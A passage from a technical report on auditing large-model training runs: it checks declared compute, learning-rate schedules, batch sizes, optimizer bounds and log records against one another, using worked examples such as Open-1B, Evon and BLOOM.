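The developers attribute the low figure to the slowdown caused by exact repeatability. An auditor could check this by timing the published software for a few steps. The check matters because, at the speed the developers measured for standard software, the same cluster could have trained the model in about four days.

### Predicting a run's processor-hours

The speed per processor gives a quick estimate of how long a large training run should have taken. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre. The team trained the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs.

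At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 4,096 GPUs process 2.96 million tokens per second. At that rate, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 5.07 million seconds, or 59 days, and uses 5.76 million GPU-hours. The basic formula gives 304 trillion operations per second for each GPU, which is 31% of a peak of 989 trillion and well within the normal range.

The words "up to" mean that the run may have used fewer GPUs at times and so taken longer than this estimate. With half as many GPUs, each running at the same speed, training would take 117 days but still use 5.76 million GPU-hours. An auditor should therefore compare GPU-hours first, then use the dates to check how many machines were running at each point.

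The recorded total could legitimately exceed 5.76 million GPU-hours. Restarts and slow periods would add time, as would Apertus's separate stage of training on longer texts. A total for the whole project would also include the version with 8 billion parameters, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens and took about a ninth as much arithmetic. If the scheduler's entries came to 7 million GPU-hours, the developer would have to account for the extra 1.2 million with specific jobs like these.

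Evon's records show how accurate a prediction can be. Raj and colleagues list the GPU-hours for each stage, which an auditor can compare with the number of tokens divided by the logged speed.

| Evon stage | Tokens (billions) | Predicted GPU-hours | Recorded GPU-hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training | 974.5 | 25,004 | 25,147 | 0.6% |
| High-quality text | 194.9 | 4,822 | 4,988 | 3.4% |
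| Long texts | 99.9 | 4,227 | 4,977 | 17.8% |

The broad stage ran in two segments that overlapped by 123 steps. Repeating those steps took about 53 GPU-hours, more than a third of the small difference. The long-text figure covers all the time the cluster was allocated, including start-up and recovery. Its excess of 750 GPU-hours equals less than three hours on 256 GPUs.

The close match in the broad stage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company may have calculated its GPU-hours from the step times in the log. Checking the GPU-hours against the scheduler's entries would settle the question.

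### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different test because the machines have to generate the model's answers as well as update its weights. Developers often assign these two tasks to separate groups of machines that run different software.

When some processors write answers and others update the weights, dividing the trained tokens by all the machine time makes the run look much too slow. If 96 of 128 processors write and 32 update, the updating processors are four times as fast as the overall average suggests. The auditor should apply the formula to each group separately. Updating takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, as in ordinary training, but writing takes only about two because it involves no gradient.

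For the writing group, the auditor needs to know how many tokens the model generated, which can be far more than it trained on. In Evon's reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each task. If all 16 got the same score, the program discarded them and tried again, because the model learns from the differences between answers. In a related experiment by Raj and colleagues, this rule removed 35–49% of the groups of answers that a program had marked right or wrong. An auditor who looked only at the training data would miss the machine time spent on the discarded answers.

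A search of the scheduler's records can also miss one of the groups. In Slurm, both groups may belong to a single "heterogeneous" job made of several components. Searching for the leading component's number returns all the components, but searching for any other component's number returns only that component.

Gnani used the same GPUs for writing and updating, so each entry in the scheduler's table would cover both. The released run took 763 GPU-hours for 40 steps, or about 19 per step, compared with 1.25 per step in the last stage of fine-tuning. To check the figure of 19 GPU-hours, an auditor would need a log that separately records the time and tokens for writing and for updating.

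The stage accounted for only 1.4% of the roughly 53,000 GPU-hours recorded for the released model, but it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. The model's score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 38% to 65%, and on one test in Indian languages, the share of questions it answered in English rose from 9% to 92%.

### Two estimates of training compute

Regulators have given developers a reason to calculate these quantities. Under the European Union's AI Act, some duties depend on how much computation went into training a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it:

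- from the hardware: number of processors × seconds of use × peak rate × utilisation
- from the architecture and data: 6 × parameters × training tokens, for large language models that are not sparse

An auditor can compare the hardware estimate of training compute, which can draw on the scheduler's records, with the estimate based on the declared model and data. The comparison only works if the developer did not calculate the hardware estimate's utilisation figure from the token count. Timing the training program for a few steps on the same hardware would give an independent measure of utilisation.

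An assumed utilisation can be badly wrong. The European Commission illustrates its methods with eight unnamed models and assumes 50% utilisation for the two hardware-based estimates. One of these estimates is for a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of training on H100 GPUs, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the formula based on parameters and tokens, a model of that size would have needed 108 trillion tokens to use that much computation, three times as many as any other language model on the list. Either its utilisation was far below 50% or the GPU-hours included work other than training it.

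The choice of utilisation matters just as much for Open-1B. Its parameter and token counts give 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. The hardware method gives 15 times as many at 50% utilisation, about 1.5 times as many at the developers' stated 5%, and 1.19 times as many at the 4.0% that applies with hashing switched on.

The two methods also cover different work by default. The scheduler's hours include tests of the model, failed experiments and training separate reward models that score answers. The European Commission lets developers leave all of these out, along with recomputation, but they must count the computation used to generate private training data, even for examples they discard. An auditor has to sort the jobs into these categories before comparing the estimates, and a developer could lower the total by describing a training job as an experiment.

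Under the guidelines, an estimate is acceptable if the true amount is within 30% of it. If the true value is 100, any estimate from 77 to 143 is acceptable, so two acceptable estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of almost 1.9. A comparison this loose could reveal a run several times larger than the declared one, but it would miss a stage like Evon's reinforcement learning, which was about one-twentieth the size of the permitted error.

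## Do the configured learning rate and batch size fit the shape of the curves?

Processor-hours limit how much arithmetic a run could have done, but two runs with the same hours can produce very different models if their settings differ. The learning rate and batch size affect the logged curves and the saved weights. An auditor can recompute the learning rate exactly. The tests on the loss and the weights are less exact, but copying the declared settings into the log would not guarantee that a developer passes them.

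A falling loss is weak evidence by itself that a run is training correctly. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. The system found 61 faults across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them let training continue without an error message. One fault loaded parts of a model the wrong way round, so the loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss still fell, and the run passed the system's test for stable training. An auditor therefore needs a prediction of what the loss values should be.

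The first loss in the log is easy to check. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of ln *V*. For Open-1B's 128,256 tokens, that is 11.8, and random starting weights give a slightly higher loss. If the log for such a model began at a loss of 3, the weights would have already been trained.

### Recomputing the learning rate

Most training programs log the learning rate, and the configuration contains the rule that sets it. The auditor recomputes the learning rate from that rule and subtracts it from the logged value. The difference should be zero at every step, apart from rounding.

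Open-1B's rate rises in a straight line to 0.00045 over 667 steps. At the warm-up batch size of 3,145,728 tokens, those steps cover 2.098 billion tokens, which agrees with the 2.1 billion that Donaghy and colleagues report. The main phase's larger batch would have given 3.15 billion. If the cosine curve begins where the warm-up ends, the rate after *T* billion tokens is:

rate = 0.000045 + 0.0002025 × [1 + cos(π × (*T* − 2.098) / 397.902)]

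| Tokens (billions) | Step | Predicted learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 667 | 0.000450 |
| 100 | 21,617 | 0.000392 |
| 200 | 42,810 | 0.000249 |
| 300 | 64,003 | 0.000105 |
| 360 | 76,718 | 0.0000550 |
| 400 | 80,957 | 0.0000450 |

The most informative point is at 360 billion tokens, where the batch size doubles. Because the schedule follows tokens, the learning rate should start to fall about twice as fast per step. It should drop by 0.00000024 over the last 100 steps before the change and by 0.00000046 over the first 100 after it. A schedule based on steps would not bend there. The earlier batch size increase, at 4 billion tokens, doesn't help with this test because the cosine curve is almost flat at that point.

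Small, smooth deviations usually come from a difference in convention. For example, if the developers had started the cosine at zero tokens, the rate at 200 billion tokens would be 0.0002475 instead of 0.0002492. A sudden jump at a restart is more likely to be a software fault. Wen and colleagues found five silent faults in which a resumed run differed from its checkpoint. The wrongly restored items included the learning-rate schedule, the data position and the optimizer's step count. Open-1B restarted six times, so an auditor should check the rate on both sides of each restart.

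Passing this test shows only that the log and the configuration agree. The training program calculates the logged learning rate from the configuration, but a fault or a deliberate change could make the optimizer use a different rate. The logged token count has a similar limit, because a program usually calculates it by multiplying the number of steps by the configured batch size. Other evidence is needed to show that the processors actually handled that many sequences.

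### Does the noise match the batch size?

The training loss fluctuates from step to step because each batch contains different text. The logged loss is an average over the batch, and the variance of an average of independent samples is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The standard deviation of the fluctuations is therefore proportional to 1/√(batch size), so doubling the batch size should divide it by √2, reducing it by about 29%.

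Suppose the loss on single sequences has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over Open-1B's main batch of 1,152 sequences would have a scatter of 0.0147, and the average over the late batch of 2,304 sequences would have a scatter of 0.0104. The auditor needs only the ratio of these two scatters, which doesn't depend on the true figure for single sequences.

The loss also changes slowly as the model learns, which would inflate a simple standard deviation. Subtracting each step's loss from the next removes most of this trend, and the scatter of the differences should fall by the same 29%. With 400 steps on each side of the change, the auditor can estimate each scatter to within about 4%, which is enough to tell a doubled batch from an unchanged one.

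Shifts in the data can make this test unreliable. Code, mathematics and web pages have different typical losses, so a stretch of training with more code than usual changes the average loss of every batch in it. Larger batches do not average out a shift that lasts for many steps. If such shifts accounted for half the variance before the batch size doubled, the total variance would fall by only a quarter and the scatter by 13%.

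Open-1B's log contains large shifts of this kind. Its training loss, averaged over 2,000 steps, was 2.56 at 150 billion tokens, rose to 2.66 at 250 billion and was back at 2.56 by 300 billion. Over the same period, the loss on a fixed set of held-out text fell steadily from 2.65 to 2.60. Sampling noise cannot explain the rise, because even if single steps scattered by 0.05, an average over 2,000 independent steps would scatter by only about 0.001. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to differences in the data mix. The program shuffled the documents within each file but read the files one after another, so the loss may have risen because some files contained harder text. An auditor could reconstruct any batch from the published data and the random seed, then adjust the loss for the batch's contents.

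The auditor must also know what the program logs. Open-1B doubled its batch size by doubling the number of accumulation rounds. If a program logged only the loss of the last round, the scatter would stay the same even though the batch size had doubled. A smoothed loss would also be misleading.

### Predicting the loss from the schedule

The learning rate also affects the loss itself. Each gradient comes from a sample of text, so it points only roughly in the best direction. With a high learning rate, the weights make fast progress overall but keep overshooting in the directions where the loss is most sensitive. Lowering the rate shrinks the overshoot, and the loss drops faster than it would at a constant rate.

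Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. They trained a model at a learning rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then cut the rate to 0.00009. They compared it with a run that stayed at 0.0003, at points where the two runs' learning rates added up to the same total, so 3,000 steps at the lower rate match 900 at the higher one. The run with the reduced rate had the lower loss, and the difference grew gradually to about 0.09 before levelling off.

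They built a general formula from experiments like this:

predicted loss = *L*₀ + *A* × *S*^(−α) − *D*

Here *S* is the sum of all the learning rates so far, including the warm-up. The first two terms describe training at a constant rate. *D* is the extra reduction from lowering the rate:

*D* = *B* × sum over steps *k* of (drop in the rate at step *k*) × *G*ₖ

*G*ₖ is the share of the benefit that has arrived since step *k*. It equals 1 − (*Cx* + 1)^(−β), where *x* is the sum of the rates since the drop, multiplied by the rate at step *k* raised to the power −γ. The share starts near zero and approaches one as training continues. The researchers fitted the formula's seven constants to just three training runs.

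They then predicted loss curves for schedules they had not used to fit the formula, some of them three times as long. For models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, the predictions explained 99.7–99.8% of the variance in the loss, with an average error of 0.004–0.005. *D* also separates this law from older ones that use only the final loss of each run. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) had proposed a simpler version, in which the extra reduction is a constant times a measure of how far and for how long the rate has fallen. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the simpler law had an average error of 0.005–0.007.

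An error of 0.005 is small beside the reduction of 0.09 in the two-rate experiment, so an auditor with a well-fitted law should be able to detect when a developer declared that the rate had fallen to a third but kept it constant. However, the law's constants depend on the model and the data. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) applies the simpler law to models that learn from text and images, and finds that the benefit of lowering the rate varies with the ratio of text to images. The auditor would therefore have to fit the law to small runs that use the developer's own code and data.

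The batch size also complicates the prediction. Luo and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a law of nearly the same form holds, with *B* proportional to the variance of the gradient noise. Doubling the batch size halves that variance, so lowering the learning rate afterwards should help about half as much. Their experiments kept the batch size constant within each run, so an auditor cannot assume the law holds across Open-1B's change in batch size at 360 billion tokens.

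If the developer trained several models of different sizes, the auditor can compare their curves without fitting a law. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rescaled the loss curves of a family of models and found that they coincided when the learning rate, batch size and weight decay were optimal for the amount of data. A departure from the common curve was an early sign of trouble in a run. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that settings could visibly disturb the match even if they made the results only slightly worse. But curves that don't coincide are not a sign of deceit. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't coincide because the models differ in tokens per parameter and in how quickly weight decay acts.

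### Different settings, similar curves

A good match between the logged and predicted loss curves doesn't show which settings produced the run. Luo and colleagues started from the observation that two runs tend to end at similar losses if their learning rates, summed over all steps, have the same total, even if the schedules have different shapes. The difference in final loss is large enough to measure in a controlled experiment, but an auditor with one noisy log might miss it.

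Changes in batch size and learning rate can also offset each other. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) replaces the step count with an "intrinsic time", which advances according to the learning rate. Its successor, *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), uses a 300-million-parameter model to test whether intrinsic time and the ratio of batch size to learning rate are enough to determine the loss. To the extent that they are, a developer could double both settings and halve the number of steps without changing the loss at any given token count. The step times and checkpoint counters would still show the change.

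*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that nobody can infer how a learning system works from its learning curve, since three different mechanisms produce power laws of the same shape. This is a fair warning against treating a smooth power law as evidence of a particular training recipe. The warning applies less to sudden changes, such as a drop in the loss at the step where the log records a cut in the learning rate.

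Open-1B shows how loose a simple fit can be. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a power law to each loss curve from 5 billion tokens onwards, with *T* in billions of tokens:

- training loss (averaged over 2,000 steps) ≈ 3.53 × *T*^(−0.057), which explains 71% of the variance
- held-out loss ≈ 3.44 × *T*^(−0.050), which explains 93%

The training fit is worse because of the shifts in the data, but even the held-out fit gives a poor estimate of the amount of training. It predicts a loss of 2.55 at 400 billion tokens, when the actual loss was 2.58. The fitted curve is so flat by then that it passes 2.58 at about 315 billion tokens. An auditor who used it to estimate the length of the run from the final loss would underestimate it by about 85 billion tokens.

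Numerical precision can also shift the curve. Open-1B's developers trained the same design on the same data in standard software, which does the arithmetic in 16 bits, while Open-1B mostly uses 8. By the end, the two losses differed by about 0.2, around forty times the average error of the multi-power law. An auditor who fitted the law to runs in standard software and applied it to Open-1B would find a large discrepancy even if the developers had reported the run honestly.

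### How far a weight can move

The saved weights provide a test that doesn't depend on the loss. Open-1B uses the AdamW optimizer, which limits how far any weight can move in one step, so the auditor can compare two checkpoints and check that no weight has moved further than the logged learning rates allow.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. At each step it moves the weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. Two settings, β1 and β2, determine how much of each average survives from one step to the next. Open-1B uses the values 0.9 and 0.95. If *g*₀ is the latest gradient, *g*₁ the one before it and so on, then once the corrections that Adam applies at start-up have faded:

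- *m* = 0.1 × (*g*₀ + 0.9*g*₁ + 0.9²*g*₂ + …)
- *v* = 0.05 × (*g*₀² + 0.95*g*₁² + 0.95²*g*₂² + …)

A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, limits the first sum in terms of the second:

*m*² ≤ (0.1² / 0.05) × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) × *v*, where *r* = 0.9² / 0.95 ≈ 0.853

The series adds up to 6.79, so *m*²/*v* is at most 0.2 × 6.79 = 1.357, and *m*/√*v* is at most 1.165. One step therefore can't move a weight by more than 1.165 times the learning rate, however large the gradient is. *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) gives this bound for any β1 and β2, and *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* (2021) proves an equivalent one separately.

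At Open-1B's peak learning rate, 100 steps can move a weight by at most 100 × 1.165 × 0.00045 = 0.0524. The developers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so this is the limit between neighbouring checkpoints early in the run. At the final rate, the limit is a tenth of that, 0.0052. When the rate changes between two checkpoints, the auditor finds the limit by multiplying 1.165 by the sum of the logged rates for the steps between them.

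The bound also gives the minimum number of steps needed for a given change in a weight. Suppose a weight differed by 0.08 between two checkpoints supposedly 100 steps apart at the peak learning rate. A change that large would need at least 153 steps at that rate, so either the developer left some steps out or the real learning rate was higher.

Real weights seldom come near the limit. A constant gradient moves a weight by exactly one learning rate per step. To keep it moving at 1.165 learning rates per step, the gradient would have to grow by 5.6% at every step, or about 220-fold over 100 steps. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves a tighter bound on the average update over many steps. Most gradients also keep changing direction, and a weight pushed back and forth at random ends up only about 10 learning rates from where it started after 100 steps. Hidden training could leave most weights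 within the limit, so the auditor should look at the largest changes among all 1.6 billion weights.

With β2 = 0.999, another common value, the bound is 7.27 learning rates per step, which makes the test six times weaker. The auditor should therefore take β1 and β2 from the optimizer state in the checkpoint.

A faulty restart can break the bound. Wen and colleagues found one fault in which the optimizer lost its step count, and the loss after the restart differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Without the right count, Adam repeats the corrections meant for the start of training. If Adam kept its running averages, the first update at Open-1B's settings would be 2.2 times too large.

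The limit on how far a weight can move also has to allow for weight decay and rounding. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, adds 0.1 times the weight's size to the limit of 1.165 learning rates, a negligible amount for a weight of 0.02. Rounding matters more because Open-1B stores its weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.000122 apart, and the optimizer rounds each new weight to the nearest one. This can lengthen a single move by up to 0.000061, which raises the 100-step limit from 0.0524 to 0.0585.

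When the learning rate is low, rounding has the opposite effect and stops larger weights from changing. At Open-1B's final rate, the largest possible update is 0.000052. For any weight above 0.0156 in magnitude, that is less than half the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, so the weight always rounds back to its old value. The last two checkpoints, from steps 80,900 and 80,957, should therefore agree exactly on every weight that was above that size at step 80,900. Extra training at the same low rate would also leave those weights unchanged, but extra training at 0.0001 or above could change many of them.

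Wen and colleagues observed this effect in another model. At a learning rate of 0.000005 with BF16 weights, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not, while the loss looked normal. An auditor who found most weights identical in two successive checkpoints might suspect a copied file when the cause was the number format.

### Weight decay and the size of the weights

Weight decay also affects the overall size of the weights, measured by their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). At every step, it shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, which is 0.00045 × 0.1 = 0.000045 for Open-1B at its peak learning rate. Gradient updates usually increase the norm, because they point mostly in directions unrelated to the current weights.

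The norm stops growing when the two effects balance. If a weight's updates behave like independent random moves of one learning rate each, its average square grows by (learning rate)² per step, while decay reduces it by 2 × learning rate × decay × (average square). Setting these equal gives:

typical weight = √(learning rate / (2 × decay))

At the peak rate this is √(0.00045 / 0.2) = 0.047. Open-1B's weights started at around 0.02, so their norms should have grown at first. But decay acts slowly. On its own, it would take about 22,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens, to shrink a weight to 37% of its starting value.

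The norms of Open-1B's query and key matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, are consistent with this. Donaghy and colleagues report that these norms stopped growing at around 120–180 billion tokens and that weight decay dominated from then on. The norms of the value matrices, which carry the information the model retrieves, kept growing throughout, but more and more slowly. The equilibrium formula is too simple to predict when each matrix will level off.

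The input and output matrices provide another check, because the developers exempted only the input matrix from weight decay. The output matrix grew until near 100 billion tokens and then shrank. The input matrix grew until about 250 billion tokens and then hardly changed. Rounding may have helped keep it steady, since the learning rate was by then too low to change any BF16 weight above 0.0625. If the input matrix had also steadily shrunk, an auditor would have reason to ask whether the exemption was in force.

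There is also a limit to how fast weight decay alone can shrink a norm. For Open-1B at 200 billion tokens, that limit is 0.25% per 100 steps. Decay alone would not explain a 2% fall in a query matrix's norm between neighbouring checkpoints. The developers logged norms every 100 steps, so an auditor can recompute them from the checkpoints and compare them with the log.

The effect of a given learning rate also depends on how large the weights are, because moving a weight by 0.001 matters more if the weight is 0.01 than if it is 0.1. *Puro-2B* (2026) therefore fits the multi-power law to an "effective" learning rate for one group of weights as well as to the configured rate. Two runs with the same configured schedule can have different effective rates if their weight decay differs.

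### MLPerf's rule against implausibly fast training

MLPerf Training, a benchmark competition run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, already tests whether the speed of learning fits the declared batch size. Companies compete to train a given model to a given quality in the shortest time. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, entrants may change only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up. An entrant could gain an unfair advantage by changing something else so that the model needed fewer examples to reach the required quality.

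To prevent this, the organisers collect reference convergence points. They run a standard implementation at several batch sizes and record how many training examples it needs to reach the target. As Dell, one of the entrants, explains, the reference sets a lower bound that a valid submission must not beat. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who design benchmarks, asks for at least three batch sizes and for twice as many reference runs at each as an entrant must submit. It gives these results for the Llama model:

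| Batch size | Average examples needed | Standard deviation | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 161,587 | 4,502 | 10,099 |
| 64 | 226,714 | 10,900 | 3,542 |
| 128 | 345,907 | 24,985 | 2,702 |

A batch eight times as large needs about twice as many examples but only a quarter as many steps. If a developer declared a batch size of 128 and reached the target after 170,000 examples, the actual batch might have been much smaller, or training might not have started from random weights. The second explanation matters more in an audit, because it would mean the model had undeclared earlier training.

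MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* reports that when a result was too fast, the organisers of earlier rounds adjusted it to the expected number of passes through the data. This let them remove the advantage without disqualifying the result or proving why it was too fast.

The reference can also be wrong. *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, a post by psyhtest on the organisers' public issue tracker, includes the checking program's output for a submission with a batch size of 32. The twenty reference runs had needed 215,040 examples on average, and the program allowed nothing below 206,333. The submission averaged 180,576 and failed.

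The proposed remedies were to slow the submission down with a longer warm-up and a different learning rate, or to have NVIDIA supply new reference runs. The guide's table supports new reference runs. Linear interpolation between its figures for batch sizes 16 and 64 gives about 183,300 examples at batch size 32, and the rejected submission is only 1.5% faster than that.

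## Which mismatches turn up in honest runs?

Records of honest training runs often disagree because machines fail, programs store only part of what they measure, and people change settings or count the same thing in different ways. Each cause leaves its own pattern, so an auditor can usually test an innocent explanation against the records.

### Interruptions

Lablup's 504-GPU cluster ran 224 multi-machine sessions, about three a day. Operators started 104 of them by hand, and only 13 of those reached training. One chain of automatic retries failed 30 times in a row after 25 hours of successful training. A scheduler record would show this as one long job followed by 30 short ones that have no steps in the experiment log.

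Successful restarts also take time, with loading the checkpoint and data averaging 33 minutes in the 20 that Lablup timed. On 480 training GPUs, an average load takes up 264 GPU-hours. The scheduler counts this time, but the log has no steps for it. Later sessions also had to repeat 22.6 hours of work lost in the 23 abnormal endings. Together, loading and repeated work took about 34 hours, or 2.6% of the 1,294 hours of training.

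Repeated steps are easy to recognise because the step number jumps back to the latest checkpoint. The program then processes the same data again, so the losses should almost match the first attempt. If they differ noticeably, the second attempt probably started with different weights, data or settings. For the 123 steps that Evon's two broad-training segments share, Raj and colleagues report losses that agree to within 0.00003. Donaghy and colleagues could apply a stricter test to Open-1B by comparing hashes of the repeated steps.

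When a run skips steps, like the ten in Open-1B, the optimizer's counter can fall behind the step count in the log. In an honest run, the gap should appear immediately after an event that triggers the skipping rule, such as a gradient spike, and should equal the number of steps skipped.

Failures also affect which machines a job uses. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the large training jobs, but none of the ten failures for which the GPU driver recorded error codes happened on those three. A fourth machine had three of the ten, and a fifth had two. Operators had avoided at least two of the most-excluded machines because training seemed slow on them.

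The operators kept a suspect machine out of a large job by starting a small session on it, so that the scheduler would treat it as busy. These sessions kept one machine out of the main training for 793 hours. With eight GPUs per machine, that is about 6,300 GPU-hours with no training log, and a hidden job would leave the same gap. Power and GPU activity readings would help an auditor tell an idle machine from one in use.

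### Incomplete logs

Many programs log only some of their measurements. Evon's training program logged the step time at every tenth step, so 58,084 steps of broad training should have produced 5,808 entries, and 372 steps on long texts should have produced 37. Raj and colleagues report exactly these counts. If someone had deleted entries, the log would be unlikely to fit such a simple rule throughout.

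One of Evon's fine-tuning jobs appears to have four different lengths:

| Record | Step |
|---|---|
| Configuration | 2,752 |
| Last step reached | 2,665 |
| Last line in the job's log | 2,660 |
| Last checkpoint | 2,600 |

These numbers fit a job that stopped early, printed every tenth step and saved checkpoints less often. The developers then continued from the checkpoint at step 2,400. The 265 steps that the stopped job had run past that checkpoint took about 330 GPU-hours and contributed nothing to the released model.

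The run was configured for six more steps than the size of its data would suggest. The data contained 702,824 packed sequences, which would fill 2,746 steps at 256 per step. The difference could arise because the program went through the data in 15 groups, each of which could end with a partly filled batch, adding as many as 14 steps.

Averaging can remove important details from a log. Open-1B's gradient reached 6.88 at step 43,737, when a typical value was 0.13. If the program had stored only ten-step averages, the spike would have appeared as about 0.8, well below the skipping threshold of 5, and the skipped steps would have seemed unexplained. Ten-step averages also vary about as much as single steps with a batch ten times as large, which would mislead an auditor testing the batch size.

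In many large runs, only one processor writes the log, to avoid hundreds of copies of the same line. This is harmless if the program first combines the results from all processors. If it logs only that processor's own loss, the scatter in the loss will be too large, by a factor of about seven for Open-1B's 48 GPUs (√48 ≈ 6.9). The logged speed may also be for one processor, in which case the auditor has to multiply it by the number of processors. A fault on another machine might leave no sign in such a log except slower steps.

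### Deleted checkpoints, wrong clocks and changed settings

Routine deletion of checkpoints usually follows a rule, such as keeping the latest few and every tenth one before that. Storage records can help confirm the deletions. Lablup counted 523 saves. At about 1.3 terabytes each, they add up to 677 terabytes, but storage use grew by only about 510. Deleting around 130 old checkpoints would explain the difference. The storage system's record of deletions, if it kept one, would show whether this happened.

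Clocks on different machines can also show different times. A wrong time zone shifts every entry by the same amount, usually a whole number of hours. The error from a fast clock grows, and a clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in 30 days. Either error can make a checkpoint appear to have been saved before the program reached that step.

An auditor can measure a clock error from events that appear in both records, such as checkpoint saves. The difference between the two timestamps should be constant or change smoothly, apart from jumps when an administrator corrects a clock or daylight saving begins. A single entry that is 40 minutes out, when the entries on either side match, needs another explanation. A constant offset doesn't affect durations, so it can't explain extra processor-hours.

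Planned changes to the settings can look alarming if the auditor has only the original configuration. The developers on Lablup's cluster lengthened the training texts in two stages:

| Text length (tokens) | Sequences per step | Tokens per step | Typical time between saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 13,440 | 55 million | 2.23 hours |
| 32K | 1,440 | 47 million | 3.32 hours |
| 100K | 480 | About 48 million | 1.36 hours |

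The number of sequences per step fell by a factor of 28, but the number of tokens changed by less than a fifth. A real change of settings should affect several records at about the same time. Here, the logged batch size should change when the spacing between bursts of storage traffic changes. If only the configuration file changed, someone may have edited it afterwards.

### The same word for different quantities

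Two accurate totals can differ because they cover different things. Raj and colleagues list roughly 53,000 GPU-hours for Evon. That total includes all allocated time for training on long texts, but for reinforcement learning it includes only the run that produced the released model. It leaves out retries, discarded runs, tests and experiments.

The scheduler's total should therefore be higher. One experiment with different mixtures of languages used 120 billion tokens, which would have taken about 3,100 GPU-hours at the speed of Evon's broad training, or 6% of the published total. An auditor should ask for a list of such experiments and match each one to its jobs, because otherwise a developer could attribute any amount of extra time to experiments.

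The definition of run time can also change during a project. Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, trained small language models on eight GPUs, with a separate job on each. Their early records give the time elapsed inside the program, while later ones give the whole life of the worker process, including loading, testing and saving. For a final set of 36 runs, they report both 624.5 hours of training and 627.0 hours of worker time. The difference is only 0.4%, but it would be larger if the jobs were short or took long to load.

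Those 36 runs left 44 worker records because reboots split the records of eight runs in two. Shen and Li also list 312 GPU-hours for choosing the learning rate, but these overlap with hours listed elsewhere in their accounts, so an auditor who added up every figure would count some work twice.

Failure counts vary in the same way. Lablup has several for one cluster:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
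| 23 | Training runs that ended abnormally |
| 21 | Failures of individual machines |
| 17 | Failure events in the operating records |
| 14 | Times the cluster went down |
| 10 | Machine failures with a GPU error code |

Some mismatches are mistakes. Lablup reports that failed retries took about 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. But 2.7% of the 1,294 hours of training is 35 hours on the whole 480-GPU cluster, or about 16,800 GPU-hours. Lablup probably wrote "GPU-hours" where it meant "hours", which understates the compute lost by a factor of 480.

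When a developer's definition is unclear, another record can sometimes settle it. For Open-1B, the step times show that the recalculated utilisation of 4% fits the released run better than the stated "around 5%". At the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues measured, a step in the main phase would take 21.7 seconds with hashing off, which matches 5%, and 27.9 seconds with hashing on, which matches 4%. The actual median was 28.0 seconds.

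### When software does not follow its configuration

When a run has a silent fault, such as those Wen and colleagues found, the configuration and the log can agree while the program does something else. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, covers 88 such faults with known causes. About a third came from the users' own code and another third from the training framework. Most of the rest came from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers.

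One of their examples is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that its developers trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. The training program split most layers between GPUs but kept full copies of some small ones, which should have stayed identical. It was also supposed to scale down any gradient that was too large. For the copied layers, a bug made it do this on only the first GPU, so the copies gradually diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days.

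This kind of fault could make an honest checkpoint look like a substitute. To use the model, the developers had to merge the pieces from all the GPUs, including the conflicting copies. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging raised the loss on test data by 4.7% after 4,000 steps. An auditor who tested only the merged file would find a higher loss than expected and might suspect a swap. The auditor could find the real cause by comparing the original pieces, because the copied layers would differ from one GPU to another.

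Evon's training also had a silent fault. After adding 32,000 entries to the model's vocabulary, its developers wanted to train only the new weights, so they tried to freeze the rest by setting their gradients to zero. But weight decay kept shrinking the frozen weights. Over 8,000 steps, the old vocabulary weights drifted by about 4%, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell close to that of random guessing. Raj and colleagues fixed the problem by restoring the frozen weights after every step and checking that they were identical to the originals.

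The data can also differ from the configuration. In one of Evon's reinforcement learning experiments, another model was supposed to score the answers to 70% of the tasks, and a program was supposed to check the answers to the other 30%. But the rule that discards groups of answers with identical scores removed 35–49% of the program-checked groups and none of the model-scored ones. If it removed 42%, the program-checked share would fall from 30% to 17.4% of the original total, making the real split about 80 to 20, which is roughly what the developers report.

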